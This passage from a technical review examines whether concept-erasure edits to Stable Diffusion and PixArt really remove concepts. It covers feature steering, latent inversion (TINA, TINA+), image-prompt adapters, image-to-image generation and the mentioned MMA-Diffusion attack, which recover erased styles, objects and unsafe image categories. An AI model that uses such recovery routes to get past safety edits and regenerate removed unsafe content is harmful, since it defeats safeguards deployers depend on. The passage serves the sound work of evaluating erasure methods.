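The comparison relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

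$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i\,f_i,\qquad\text{with at most 32 of the } z_i \text{ above zero.}$$

The vector $h$ is the activation at one cell of the image grid, each $f_i$ is a dictionary entry called a feature, and $z_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something a person would recognize, such as fur. Shi and colleagues train the autoencoders only on activations from the original model, so that the edit doesn't influence the dictionary, and use the same dictionary to describe both models.

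To find the features that belong to a concept, the audit uses pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with one word changed, such as a cat on a street and a dog on a street. The original and edited models each generate pictures from both prompts. The audit keeps a case only if the original model draws a cat for the cat prompt but not for the dog prompt, and the edited model draws no cat for the cat prompt. About a fifth of candidate cases dropped out because the edited model still drew the concept from an ordinary prompt. For 11 of the 78 combinations of concept and erasure method, too few cases remained to run the audit.

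The procedure then chooses 3 of 38 places in the U-Net where the original model responds most strongly to the concept. Each feature there gets a score

$$V=A\,(1-R).$$

$A$ measures how large and consistent the difference between "cat" and "dog" is for that feature in the original model. $R$, between 0 and 1, is the share of that difference that survives in the edited model. A high score means that the feature responded to cats before the edit and responds much less afterwards. The procedure keeps the ten highest-scoring features at each place, 30 in all, together with their average cat-minus-dog difference in the original model, $\pi$. During generation it adds them to the edited model's activations:

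$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot(W_d\,\pi).$$

$W_d$ holds the dictionary entries, $\sigma$ restores the scale of each channel, and $\alpha$ sets the strength, which Shi and colleagues choose on a separate set of scenes. The added vector is the same in every cell of the grid and at every denoising step, so it can't specify where the cat sits or which way it faces. If a whole cat appears in a sensible place, the edited model must have turned this uniform vector into one.

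The main control is a random direction, which assigns the same values to other features in the dictionary and is added at the same strength. The table gives the share of test cases in which a detector found the concept after the intervention. The edited models scored zero without the intervention, and random directions scored at most 8 per cent in any of these combinations.

| Concept | Original model | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u |
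|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 76% | 74% | 10% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Truck | 100% | 62% | 96% | 79% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 92% | 69% | 18% |
| Seurat's style | 84% | 78% | 94% | 55% |
| Van Gogh's style | 68% | 15% | 12% | 0% |
| Monet's style | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 0% | 9% | 3% |

For cats and fire hydrants, ESD-u again recovers much less than ESD-x or UCE. Plausibly, the cross-attention edits in ESD-x and UCE keep the "cat" signal out of the image, and the intervention supplies a substitute further along, where the unedited layers can respond to it. ESD-u changes those layers, so they would respond less. But ESD-u also leaves cross-attention untouched and still receives the normal "cat" signal from the prompt, so adding more of that signal may not counteract whatever ESD-u changed. Even so, the intervention worked well on ESD-u for bicycles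 and trucks.

The table probably makes the audit look more successful than it is. Shi and colleagues ran the audit twice for each combination, using a different rule each time to choose locations in the U-Net, and the table reports the better result. They also made some design choices after seeing test results, and they call these experiments exploratory. When they fixed the procedure in advance and tried it on new pictures for cats and UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 cases (15 per cent), against 0 of 48 for random directions. The effect persisted but fell short of the 20-point margin they had required to call a concept recovered.

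The detector can also respond to pictures without a whole cat, including some with cat fur but no cat. For bicycles erased with UCE, the 100 per cent includes pictures in which repeated bicycle frames crowd out the person the prompt asked for. Pictures of fire hydrants often lost their scene too. Three people judged a sample of the pictures for cats erased with UCE by a stricter standard, which required a recognizable cat in the scene the prompt described. Ten of 20 pictures with the intervention met it, compared with 1 of 20 with a random direction. The sample is small, but it is better evidence than the detector's results that the edited model can still draw a proper cat.

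Adding a direction built for a different concept restored the target in only 4 per cent of cases on average, compared with 40 per cent for the matching direction, so a strong push toward an arbitrary concept is not enough. In a test with cats and UCE, Shi and colleagues also gave the original and edited models identical latents, time steps and text. The cat features still responded more weakly in the edited model, so they did not seem weaker just because the two models were drawing different pictures.

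None of these controls shows where the cat came from. The dictionary and the vector $\pi$ both come from the original model and contain information about cats, as Shi and colleagues stress. The vector can even make a cat appear when the prompt doesn't mention one. Three explanations remain open. The edit may have weakened a response that the intervention strengthens again, the intervention may bypass the edited layers, or the model may be building the cat from the information the intervention supplies. The uniform push counts against the third explanation, since a few vectors without any layout are a poor description of a cat. But the dictionary entries are the original model's own components, and a denoiser that can generate fur, eyes and four-legged animals could perhaps combine them into a cat. Running the same intervention on a model trained without cats would separate these explanations.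 *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that concepts erased by six methods came back after minimal fine-tuning, but this evidence has the same problem, since the new examples also supply the concept.

The zeros for Monet need to be interpreted as cautiously as the high figures for objects. They are partly explained by the detector's cutoff, which only 47 per cent of the original model's Monet pictures passed. The choice of direction matters more. When Shi and colleagues added the plain average difference between activations with and without the concept, without using a dictionary or selecting features, the brushwork of Monet, Van Gogh and Kirchner came back. A style may be spread over so many features that 30 capture too little of it. The choice of features also matters for a cat. In a separate comparison at equal strength, features chosen by a rule from an earlier erasure method, SAeUron,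 restored the cat in 21 of 48 cases, while those chosen by the audit's rule restored it in 8.

Shi and colleagues therefore warn that an audit that fails to recover a concept is evidence only about the directions, places and strengths it tried. An auditor who ran only the 30-feature version on Monet would have found nothing and might have certified the style as removed, even though a cruder direction brought the brushwork back.

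## Does reconstructing an image show that the model kept the concept?

Inversion starts from a finished picture, whereas the completion test started from a latent that the original model had partly denoised. An auditor takes a picture of a church and searches for a starting latent from which the edited model, given an empty prompt, reproduces the picture. The model never computes keys and values for the word "church", so an edit that redirects them does not prevent the reconstruction.

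### Running the sampler backwards

Inversion needs a sampler that adds no random noise, so that each starting latent leads to exactly one picture. The usual choice is DDIM, short for Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models. As before, let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the amounts of picture and noise in the latent at step $t$, with $t=0$ for the clean latent. One step estimates the clean latent and then mixes back a little less of the noise it has just predicted:

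$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{a_t},\qquad z_{t-1}=a_{t-1}\,\hat z_0+b_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t).$$

Solving for $z_t$ gives the same step in reverse:

$$z_t=\frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}\,z_{t-1}+\Big(b_t-\frac{a_t\,b_{t-1}}{a_{t-1}}\Big)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t).$$

The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation because the denoiser needs $z_t$ as input to predict its noise. Standard inversion uses the prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead, which is nearly the same. The error in each step is small but adds up over 50 steps.

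With an empty prompt, the two predictions that classifier-free guidance compares are identical, so guidance has no effect and the latent alone determines the picture. The latent holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture. A learned embedding holds only 768 and must work for pictures the auditor has not seen. An inverted latent could therefore encode the entire church, and most of the dispute about these tests is over how much of the church it encodes.

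### Nine methods and six concepts

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick et al., 2024) is an early study that applies inversion to concept erasure. It tests nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using six concepts: Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes, the tench (a freshwater fish) and a category of unsafe images. It does not test every method on every concept, and it tests UCE only on Van Gogh's style and the unsafe category.

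They hypothesized that a model without the concept should have no starting latent that is both plausible as random noise and able to produce a good picture of the concept. They measured picture quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, and treated 25 decibels or more as high quality. At 27.6 decibels, the typical error is about 4 per cent of the brightness range.

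Plausibility is harder to measure. A starting latent is normally a draw from a standard normal distribution, and its negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi+\frac12\lVert z\rVert^2,\qquad D=16{,}384,$$

which comes to about 23,250 for a random draw, give or take 90. Rusanovsky and colleagues computed this for the latents of all the concept's pictures and measured how far the resulting distribution was from that of random draws. They then divided by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A relative distance near 1 means that churches are about as plausible as ordinary photographs, and a high one would mean that the edit had pushed churches out of reach.

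| Concept | Quality, unedited model | Quality, edited models | Relative distance, unedited model | Relative distance, edited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 27.61 dB | 27.27–27.61 dB | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |
| Church | 28.71 dB | 28.71–28.76 dB | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Garbage truck | 28.97 dB | 28.93–29.01 dB | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 |
| Parachute | 32.47 dB | 32.33–32.50 dB | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
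| Tench | 31.41 dB | 31.41 dB | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |

For Van Gogh, UCE scored 27.56 decibels and a relative distance of 1.51. A classifier detected his style in 88 per cent of the reconstructions from the unedited model and from each of the six edited ones.

Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the methods did not truly erase the concepts. The table is consistent with that conclusion, but the results could look the same if the test didn't depend on what the model has learned about churches. Models edited by methods as different as a light adapter and heavy retraining all reconstructed churches to within 0.05 decibels of one another, which is suspiciously uniform. The comparison with the unedited model shows that erasure made no difference to the score, but not whether any other loss of knowledge would have.

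The likelihood measure has a more specific weakness, which is that its formula uses only the latent's length. An auditor could take the clean latent of a church picture and rescale it to length 128, the typical length of a random draw. It would score as perfectly plausible while still containing the church. Rusanovsky and colleagues note a related problem. The all-zero latent has the highest likelihood but produces a poor picture, so they use relative scores. A plausible length is also weak evidence of how often ordinary sampling would produce a church.

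They also searched for several latents per picture and, starting from ten unrelated photographs, found ten well-separated latents that all led to roughly the same target. This suggests that blocking one latent would not block the picture. But the unedited model gave similar results, with 23.22 decibels for Van Gogh against 23.09 for the model edited with UCE. Part of the variety comes from the image decoder, since the search begins with different clean latents that decode to nearly the same picture.

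One of Rusanovsky and colleagues' own demonstrations raises a doubt about using inversion to test whether a model kept a concept. They cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result on a model with churches erased. The model redrew the shuffled picture, though badly, at 15 decibels against 26.3 for the intact church. The latent was also less plausible, with a negative log-likelihood of 23,890 against 23,050. They take these worse scores as a sign that inversion is not too powerful to serve as a test. But the model had presumably never learned to draw shuffled churches, and it still produced something recognizable as the target.

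This early test also used the text route, because each picture's caption guided its inversion. The caption therefore passed through the edited matrices, and the latent could compensate for any effect the edit had on the words.

### Redrawing Van Gogh without words

*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) had the edited model invert and redraw pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, using an empty prompt instead of captions for both steps.

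Standard inversion works poorly without text. It recovers the layout of a Van Gogh picture but loses much of the brushwork, because the small errors add up. TINA therefore goes back to the exact reverse equation. Writing $f(z_t)$ for its right-hand side, it adjusts $z_t$ at every step to reduce

$$\lVert f(z_t)-z_t\rVert^2 .$$

At zero, the latent lies on a path that the edited model would follow. After Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) erased the tench from a model, a classifier recognized the fish in 30 per cent of pictures after standard text-guided inversion, 46 per cent after too little refinement, and 70 per cent after full refinement.

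For Van Gogh's style, the recovery rate was 72 per cent for MACE and 74 per cent for RECE. With learned embeddings, the rates were 26 and 40 per cent. Xiang and colleagues write that TINA's success "proves that current methods merely obscure concepts".

TINA and the learned embedding do different tasks. TINA receives a finished Van Gogh picture and has to reproduce it, while the learned embedding comes from six example pictures and has to produce 50 new ones. Xiang and colleagues observed that the embedding also tended to produce portraits of Van Gogh himself, which don't necessarily count as his style. Even if two models have kept the same amount of the concept, the one tested on copying should score higher than the one tested on making new pictures.

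As a second kind of evidence, Xiang and colleagues collected 50 inverted latents for each of four erased objects and plotted them in two dimensions. The latents did not group by object, but the activations they caused deep inside the edited denoiser did. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the latent is noise and that the model supplies the concept. The plot is weak support, since a latent's 16,384 numbers can contain information that doesn't show up as clusters in two dimensions. And if a latent does encode a church, we would expect church-specific activations as the network decodes it.

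### A network that has learned nothing

An extreme case shows how a latent can carry the whole picture. Suppose a denoiser has learned nothing and always predicts zero noise. The DDIM step then only rescales the latent, and the reverse equation gives

$$z_T=a_T\,z_0 .$$

The starting latent is a faint copy of the church, because $a_T$ is close to zero. Running the sampler forward scales it back to full strength and reproduces the church exactly, even though this "model" contains no information about churches or anything else.

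A real denoiser is less trivial, but the same principle applies. Deterministic sampling maps 16,384 numbers to 16,384 numbers. If each step can be undone, every picture has a starting latent whatever the network learned, so the latent's existence is no evidence about which concepts the network learned.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported this problem in their own method five months later, in *TINA+*, after running the audit on a U-Net with random weights. TINA produced Van Gogh's style from this network in 60 per cent of 50 pictures. For pictures of a celebrity, a face recognizer identified the right person in 88 per cent. Standard inversion without refinement did almost as well, at 48 and 86 per cent.

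These controls weaken the March results. MACE's 72 per cent is only six pictures out of 50 above the random network's score, and STEREO's 44 per cent is below it. TINA's figures alone are not enough to distinguish an edited Stable Diffusion from a network that was never trained on pictures.

### Checking the energy of the path

The remedy in TINA+ relies on a difference between the two kinds of path. When real noise gradually replaces a picture, the latent's energy, which is the sum of its squared entries, changes in a predictable way. The cross term between picture and noise averages to zero, so the expected energy at step $t$ is

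$$m_t=a_t^2\lVert z_0\rVert^2+b_t^2D,$$

with variance

$$v_t=2b_t^4D+4a_t^2b_t^2\lVert z_0\rVert^2 .$$

The energy moves from that of the clean picture to $D$, the energy of pure noise. TINA+ measures how many standard deviations the latent is from this expectation,

$$r_t=\frac{\lVert z_t\rVert^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

The zero-noise denoiser fails this check badly. Its starting latent has almost no energy, while a random latent averages 16,384 (with a standard deviation of 181), so $r_T$ is about −90. Xiang and colleagues measured the same kind of collapse in the random U-Net, where the energy even moved in the wrong direction. In the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the energy stayed close to the expected curve.

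TINA+ penalizes a path in the search only when its energy falls far below the expected value. It does not penalize small deviations in either direction, because an inverted latent is not a random draw and need not match the average exactly.

TINA+ also skips the start of the inversion, where the picture is still almost clean and neighbouring steps barely differ. It mixes random noise into the picture and inverts from there. This alone lowered the random network's score for Van Gogh from 60 to 28 per cent, probably because an untrained network cannot clean up the noise. Adding the energy penalty lowered the score to zero for both Van Gogh and the celebrity.

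The table gives the results for Van Gogh. AdvUnlearn, like STEREO, trains against attempts to restore the concept.

| Model | Learned embedding | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 8% | 70% | 60% |
| MACE | 26% | 72% | 72% |
| RECE | 40% | 74% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 44% | 70% | 68% |
| STEREO | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| Average of the eight edited models tested | 23.8% | 69.5% | 66.8% |
| Random network | – | 60% | 0% |

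The remedy removed the random network's entire result but lowered the edited models' results by less than 3 points on average. Results for objects were similar. Averaged over eight methods, TINA+ recovered churches in 89.5 per cent of pictures and tenches in 75 per cent. UCE is missing from the style and object tests. Its only figure is for the unsafe category, where TINA+ succeeded in 97.5 per cent of cases.

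TINA+ also worked on PixArt, a newer image generator whose denoiser is a transformer. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced none in 50 pictures, but TINA+ produced them in 42.

### A dog model that redraws churches

The random network is a weak control for the claim that edited models retained the Van Gogh concept. It lacks everything Stable Diffusion learned in training, including edges, textures and how to remove noise, so TINA+ only distinguishes trained denoisers from untrained ones. An auditor of erasure needs to distinguish a denoiser that learned about churches, for example, from a good denoiser that didn't.

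In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) took a small diffusion model trained only on dog faces and inverted pictures of other things into its latent space. From those latents, the frozen model accurately redrew human faces, churches and galaxies. This suggests that a model can reconstruct an image of something it never learned, though the result may not carry over in full to Stable Diffusion, because the dog-face model works on pixels, has no text input and is far smaller in scope.

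An energy check would probably not have caught this. Zhu and colleagues measured the average distance between two inverted latents as 607.4 for dogs and 609.9 for churches. The latents are almost at right angles, so the squared distance is about twice the energy, and the energies of the two groups differ by less than 1 per cent. A check at the end of the path that accepts the dogs should therefore also accept the churches. Yet a linear classifier told the two groups apart with 99 per cent accuracy, so the latents held information about what the picture shows that had almost no effect on their overall energy.

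*There and Back Again* (2024) supports the same conclusion for several kinds of diffusion model, including latent ones. It found that neighbouring entries of inverted latents are much more correlated than those of real noise, so the latents are not the independent random numbers from which a model normally starts. These correlations can encode a picture without changing the latent's energy, which is a single total over all entries.

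The original claim that inversion proves retention is therefore too strong. After erasure, these models can still reconstruct a Van Gogh picture along a path with normal energy, which an untrained network cannot do. They may be able to do this because they kept Van Gogh's style, or because any general-purpose denoiser can follow the brushwork encoded in the latent. Neither TINA nor TINA+ can distinguish these explanations. STEREO's lower score suggests that some erasure does reach the image layers. In the failed cases, the composition came back without the brushwork, which would be hard to explain if the latent always carried the entire picture.

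### Latents from the edited model and from the original

One way to reduce the fitting problem is to find the latent on a different model. Weng and colleagues, who also moved learned embeddings between models, tried this with pictures of ten everyday classes drawn by the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. They inverted the pictures with the original model and, for comparison, with the edited model, then had the edited model redraw them in both cases. They used standard inversion, without refinement or an energy check. A detector found the object in 96.1 per cent of the original model's pictures, so that is roughly the highest rate to expect from the redrawn ones.

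| Method | Ordinary prompt, random latent | Edited model alone, empty prompt | Latent from the original, empty prompt | Edited model alone, concept named | Latent from the original, concept named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 92.9% | 57.3% | 57.5% | 39.5% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 91.2% | 34.7% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% | 59.7% | 28.0% |

The tests with the edited model alone have the same weakness as TINA without the energy penalty. For example, UCE redirects the concept's name, but the object still returned 91.2 per cent of the time when the concept was named, presumably because the latent had adjusted to the redirected text. When the latent came from the original model and could not adjust, the rate was 34.7 per cent.

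With an empty prompt, UCE is the only method for which the source of the latent makes no difference. This is probably because UCE hardly changes how the model responds to an empty prompt, so the edited and original models follow nearly the same path from the same latent. ESD and Receler seem to change that response more, so the original's latents more often lead to a different image. The 95.2 per cent shows that UCE left the model's unprompted behaviour almost unchanged. It doesn't show that UCE kept airplanes or frogs in particular, because, as Weng and colleagues stress, an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information".

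For some closed-form edits, it follows from the algebra that the edited model reconstructs images as well as the original. *SPEED*, the method of Li, Wang and colleagues, keeps the empty prompt's cross-attention outputs unchanged, so with an empty prompt the edited denoiser is the same function as the original. An inversion audit with an empty prompt therefore adds no new information. The two models also draw the same unprompted picture from any random latent. If one in a thousand unprompted pictures from the original shows a church, so does one in a thousand from the edited model. Those churches would be much better evidence of suppression than a high reconstruction rate, because neither the empty prompt nor the random latent supplies anything about churches. Measuring how often the original draws a given concept unprompted would take little compute, but none of these inversion studies reports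 it.

Weng and colleagues also took latents from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and redrew them with edited versions of 1.4. The rate was 89.9 per cent for ESD and 90.5 for Receler, well above the rates with latents from 1.4. Weng and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between versions places the latents outside the region where the edit suppresses the concept. That explanation does not fit UCE, whose rate fell from 95.2 per cent with latents from 1.4 to 78.1 with latents from 1.5.

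The proposed defence gives a rough idea of how much the latent contributes. Partway through the redrawing, it uses cross-attention maps to find the cells linked to the concept and replaces them with fresh noise. With the edited model alone and an empty prompt, the recovery rate fell from 94.9 to 54.4 per cent for UCE and from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD, so a good part of the object came from the information in those cells. The rest is hard to attribute, because the mask may have missed part of the object or the surroundings may have suggested it, as in the inpainting test. For UCE with the defence, automobiles still appeared in 82 per cent of pictures, but trucks in only 26.7 per cent.

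### Controls that would settle more

Like the learned-embedding and completion tests, the inversion studies don't include a full-scale model trained without the concept as a control. If TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style from such a model in 70 per cent of pictures, the 72 per cent for MACE would not be evidence that MACE had left the style in the model.

An easier substitute is available. Xiang and colleagues chose parachutes for PixArt because that model cannot draw a tench even before editing. Inverting pictures of tenches on the unedited PixArt would show how often the audit "recovers" a concept the model never had in usable form. The comparison would be imperfect, since PixArt may have seen some tenches in training without learning to draw them on request, but a high score would be a clear reason to doubt the audit.

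Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggests another check. When they added randomness to the sampling, the dog model's reconstruction of a human face drifted toward a dog, because the model could no longer follow the latent exactly and relied on what it had learned. An auditor could add randomness in the same way while reconstructing a church from its inverted latent, using the edited model and then the original for comparison. If the picture changes into a different church, the model is generating a church from what it learned, but if it changes into a barn or an office block, the first church probably came from the latent.

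## Can a reference image bring the concept back?

An inverted latent can hold an entire picture, which makes a good reconstruction hard to interpret. An image-prompt adapter gives the model much less information, because it condenses a reference picture into a few vectors that the denoiser uses alongside the prompt. These vectors pass through their own matrices, so editing $W_k$ and $W_v$ doesn't change how the denoiser processes them.

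### A second set of keys and values

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, built such an add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A CLIP image encoder turns the reference picture into a single embedding. A small trained network then turns that embedding into four vectors of 768 numbers, the same length as a text embedding. Each of the denoiser's 16 cross-attention layers gets a second attention operation for these four vectors, and the layer adds the two results:

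$$Z=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V+\lambda\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V',\qquad K'=W'_k\,c_{\text{img}},\quad V'=W'_v\,c_{\text{img}}.$$

The first term is ordinary cross-attention to the text. The second uses the same queries $Q$ but computes its keys and values from the picture vectors $c_{\text{img}}$ with two new matrices, $W'_k$ and $W'_v$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the picture affects the result. Each term has its own softmax, so the four picture vectors don't compete with the 77 text positions for attention.

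A closed-form edit changes $W_k$ and $W_v$, which appear only in the first term. Suppose someone supplies a photo of a puppy and leaves the prompt empty. The first term is then the output for the empty prompt, which a careful edit preserves, and the second term and every other layer are the same as before the edit. An edit like SPEED is designed to keep the empty-prompt outputs exactly as they were, so the edited and original models should generate the same picture of a puppy from the same photo and starting latent. Classifier-free guidance doesn't change this, because its other branch uses an empty prompt and a zeroed image embedding.

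If the prompt also names the puppy, the first term pushes the output toward a cat and the second toward a puppy. The result depends on $\lambda$ and the picture, and we can't determine it from the algebra alone.

### Does the adapter restore the old matrices?

Ye and colleagues start $W'_k$ and $W'_v$ as copies of $W_k$ and $W_v$ to speed up training, so an adapter built on the original model begins with the unedited projections. At that point, passing the text embedding for "puppy" through the new matrices would still give its old key and value.

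Ye and colleagues train the copies for a million steps on about 10 million captioned pictures, together with the network that produces the four vectors, but they don't report how much the copies change. The adapter therefore adds matrices that began as copies of the old projections and that the edit never touched, though it would be too strong to say that it restores the old projections.

The resemblance isn't essential either, because the picture vectors and the new matrices only have to work with each other and the rest of the denoiser. If someone trained an adapter on an edited model, the new matrices would start as copies of the edited ones, but training could adjust both the vectors and the matrices to make up for the edit.

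An existing adapter should also work on an edited model without retraining. Ye and colleagues trained theirs once, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it worked on version 1.4 and on three models that other people had fine-tuned from 1.5. A closed-form edit changes only about 2 per cent of the denoiser's weights, so it is unlikely to stop the adapter from working.

However, this argument rests on the architecture, and there seems to be no published test of an image-prompt adapter on a model edited with UCE, RECE or MACE. The benchmark by Weng and colleagues tests erasure beyond text prompts, covering learned embeddings and inverted latents, but it does not include adapters.

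### Other ways for a picture to enter

Some adapters do send the picture through the edited matrices. The style version of T2I-Adapter and the global version of Uni-ControlNet append picture vectors to the text embeddings, and the existing cross-attention layers process the longer sequence. After a UCE edit, these vectors go through the same filter $M$ as the text. A picture vector that overlaps with the edited embedding of "puppy" would shift toward "cat", though nobody seems to have measured this overlap.

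The appending designs, which an edit can affect, also transfer less of the reference image. On a standard set of 5,000 photographs, Ye and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between each reference and the images generated from it. It was 0.828 for their adapter, 0.736 for Uni-ControlNet and 0.648 for T2I-Adapter. They attribute this to the old matrices, which were trained on text and lose detail specific to images.

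A reference picture can also guide generation through self-attention. The denoiser processes a noisy version of the reference alongside the new picture, and the new picture's cells attend to both. This needs no training or new weights, and a cross-attention edit doesn't affect it. But in the finest layers, every cell of the new picture can draw on 4,096 cells of the reference at every denoising step, so fur that appears this way may be little more than a copy of the reference's.

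Spatial control networks take an outline, a depth map or a pose instead of a full picture. ControlNet keeps the original denoiser fixed and adds a trained copy of its encoder half. The copy's cross-attention layers have their own $W_k$ and $W_v$, which, unlike the adapter's, read the prompt. An off-the-shelf copy would come from the original model, so these matrices would be unedited. If a church comes back with a control network, the outline, the edited denoiser and the unedited copy could therefore each have contributed. Ye and colleagues list 361 million trainable parameters for one version of ControlNet, about 40 per cent of the size of the denoiser.

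Other techniques learn from a few pictures of one subject. Textual Inversion learns only a vector, which then has to pass through the edited layer. DreamBooth trains the denoiser's weights, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it can preserve a particular pet's identity better than IP-Adapter. Because DreamBooth changes the model under test, its results belong with the evidence from fine-tuning.

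### Starting from a picture instead of noise

The remaining route, image-to-image generation, has been tested directly. It adds random noise to a finished picture and lets the model denoise the result, usually with a prompt. Unlike inversion, it doesn't fit the latent to the model. The picture's details survive if little noise is added, but only the broad shapes remain after a lot.

Han and Li (2026) ran this test in *ForceForget* on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which several methods had erased a category of unsafe images. In one condition, the starting images were 800 pictures from the original model that showed the concept, and each edited model generated five new pictures from each. In the other, every run started from the same harmless picture, with 500 random seeds. The prompt named the concept in both conditions.

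Han and Li's comparison includes Co-Erasing, a method from *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) that uses pictures as well as words during erasure. Han and Li's own method, ForceForget, trains the cross-attention layers by reinforcement learning, with a reward for safe pictures.

| Method | Concept found, starting picture shows it | Concept found, harmless starting picture |
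|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 87.6% | 12.8% |
| RECE | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| MACE | 91.6% | 9.0% |
| Co-Erasing | 90.3% | 6.2% |
| ForceForget | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The second column is better evidence that a model kept the concept, although the first looks worse for the edits. When the starting picture already shows the concept, a denoiser that only cleans up its input would score high. The harmless picture doesn't show the concept, so the 39.4 per cent for RECE must come from the model's response to the prompt and to whatever else the picture contains.

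That figure is hard to use because Han and Li give no result for the unedited model or for the same prompt without a picture. The closest comparison is a set of 200 user prompts, on which RECE produced unsafe content 4 per cent of the time and the original model 22 per cent, but those are different prompts. All 500 harmless runs also started from the same picture, which may happen to favour some methods.

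ForceForget's model may still hold the concept despite the 3.6 per cent result. ForceForget edits the text path, and the prompt in this test named the concept, so the text could steer the picture away from what the latent showed. An empty prompt would remove that steering, but Han and Li didn't report a test with one. For Van Gogh's style, they show only example pictures.

The other direct test uses inpainting, in which a model fills in part of a picture. *Concept Corrector* (2025) applied the image part of MMA-Diffusion, an attack designed to get past safety mechanisms, to inpainting models. The attack succeeded 38.1 per cent of the time with RECE and 37.7 per cent with MACE. Scores this close would be expected if the surrounding picture mattered more than the edit, a difficulty shared by the inpainting test of Lu, Kriplani and colleagues.

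### What the picture supplies and what the model remembers

*Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* argues that a model which has erased a concept should "under no circumstance, produce content depicting that concept". It reasons that text-to-image generation and image editing use the same denoiser, so if the model still produces unacceptable images when given an input image, the weights that produce them must still be there.

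This doesn't follow when the input contains the concept. A denoiser trained only on dog faces can redraw a church from an inverted latent. An adapter passes on less information than a latent does, but it still gives the denoiser a description of a church, which the denoiser can combine with its general ability to draw stone, windows and towers.

The adapter also contains knowledge of its own. Its image encoder was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, and its 22 million trainable parameters were trained on 10 million more. These pictures almost certainly included churches and puppies. Some of a church's appearance could therefore be stored in $W'_v$, outside the model that the auditor wants to test.

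The argument that the model retains knowledge of the concept starts from how little information the adapter passes on. The four vectors contain 3,072 numbers, but they all come from one embedding of 1,024 numbers, while the latent of a picture contains 16,384. The embedding can't hold the position of each window, so the denoiser has to supply the layout and much of the detail. Ye and colleagues count this as a limitation because the pictures resemble the reference in content and style but don't closely reproduce a particular subject.

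A general-purpose denoiser could invent plausible windows, however, so the missing detail has to be specific to the concept. Suppose the reference is a plain outline of Snoopy and the prompt doesn't name him. If the edited model fills in the black ears and red collar, neither the outline nor general knowledge of dogs explains them. For Van Gogh, the reference could likewise be an outline of a village street, which contains none of his brushwork. In both cases, the experiment would have to rule out a control network with a copied text path as the source of the detail.

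The choice of adapter matters for the same reason. Ye and colleagues also built a 16-vector version that reads a grid of features instead of one embedding. It follows the reference image more closely and picks up its spatial layout. This makes it more useful to users but less suitable for an audit, because more of the result comes from the reference image.

As with learned embeddings and inversion, comparing the edited model with one that never learned the concept, using the same adapter on both, would settle the question. If the model that never learned the concept drew churches from reference photos almost as often, the photo and the adapter would explain nearly all of the edited model's success. A much lower rate would mean that most of that success depends on something the edited model learned in training and kept. For an edit like SPEED, the original model could replace the edited one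 in this comparison, since the two draw the same pictures when the prompt is empty.

An adapter fits models that descend from the same base, but one adapter probably wouldn't fit two models trained separately from scratch, because their internal features would differ. One solution is to train a model without churches, copy it, and continue training one copy with churches and the other without. The adapter's training pictures would also have to leave out churches, or the adapter would supply what the test is meant to detect.

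An easier check is to give the unedited model reference photos of something it can't have seen, such as a toy designed after its training data were collected. If the adapter reproduces the toy as faithfully as it reproduces a church, its success with churches is little evidence that the model is drawing on memory. If the toy only loosely resembles its photos while the church comes out right, the model's memory is probably contributing a good part of the church.

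### Erasure that learns from pictures

Text-based erasure leaves many image routes open, so several newer methods use pictures during erasure. Co-Erasing is the closest to the adapter route. It attaches an image branch like IP-Adapter's during training, gives the model the concept's name together with a picture of it, and trains the denoiser to steer away from the combination. The branch is then removed. For the unsafe category, a prompt-search tool succeeded in 76.05 per cent of cases after text-only erasure and 16.96 per cent after the full method.

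During training, a refinement step replaces each picture's vectors with weighted averages of the vectors for the concept's name, and the picture determines only the weights. The step helps the model attend to a church's windows, for example, rather than to the trees beside it. A real adapter isn't restricted to these averages, so the training may not carry over to it. The training didn't carry over to starting pictures, where Han and Li found the concept in 90.3 per cent of Co-Erasing's outputs.

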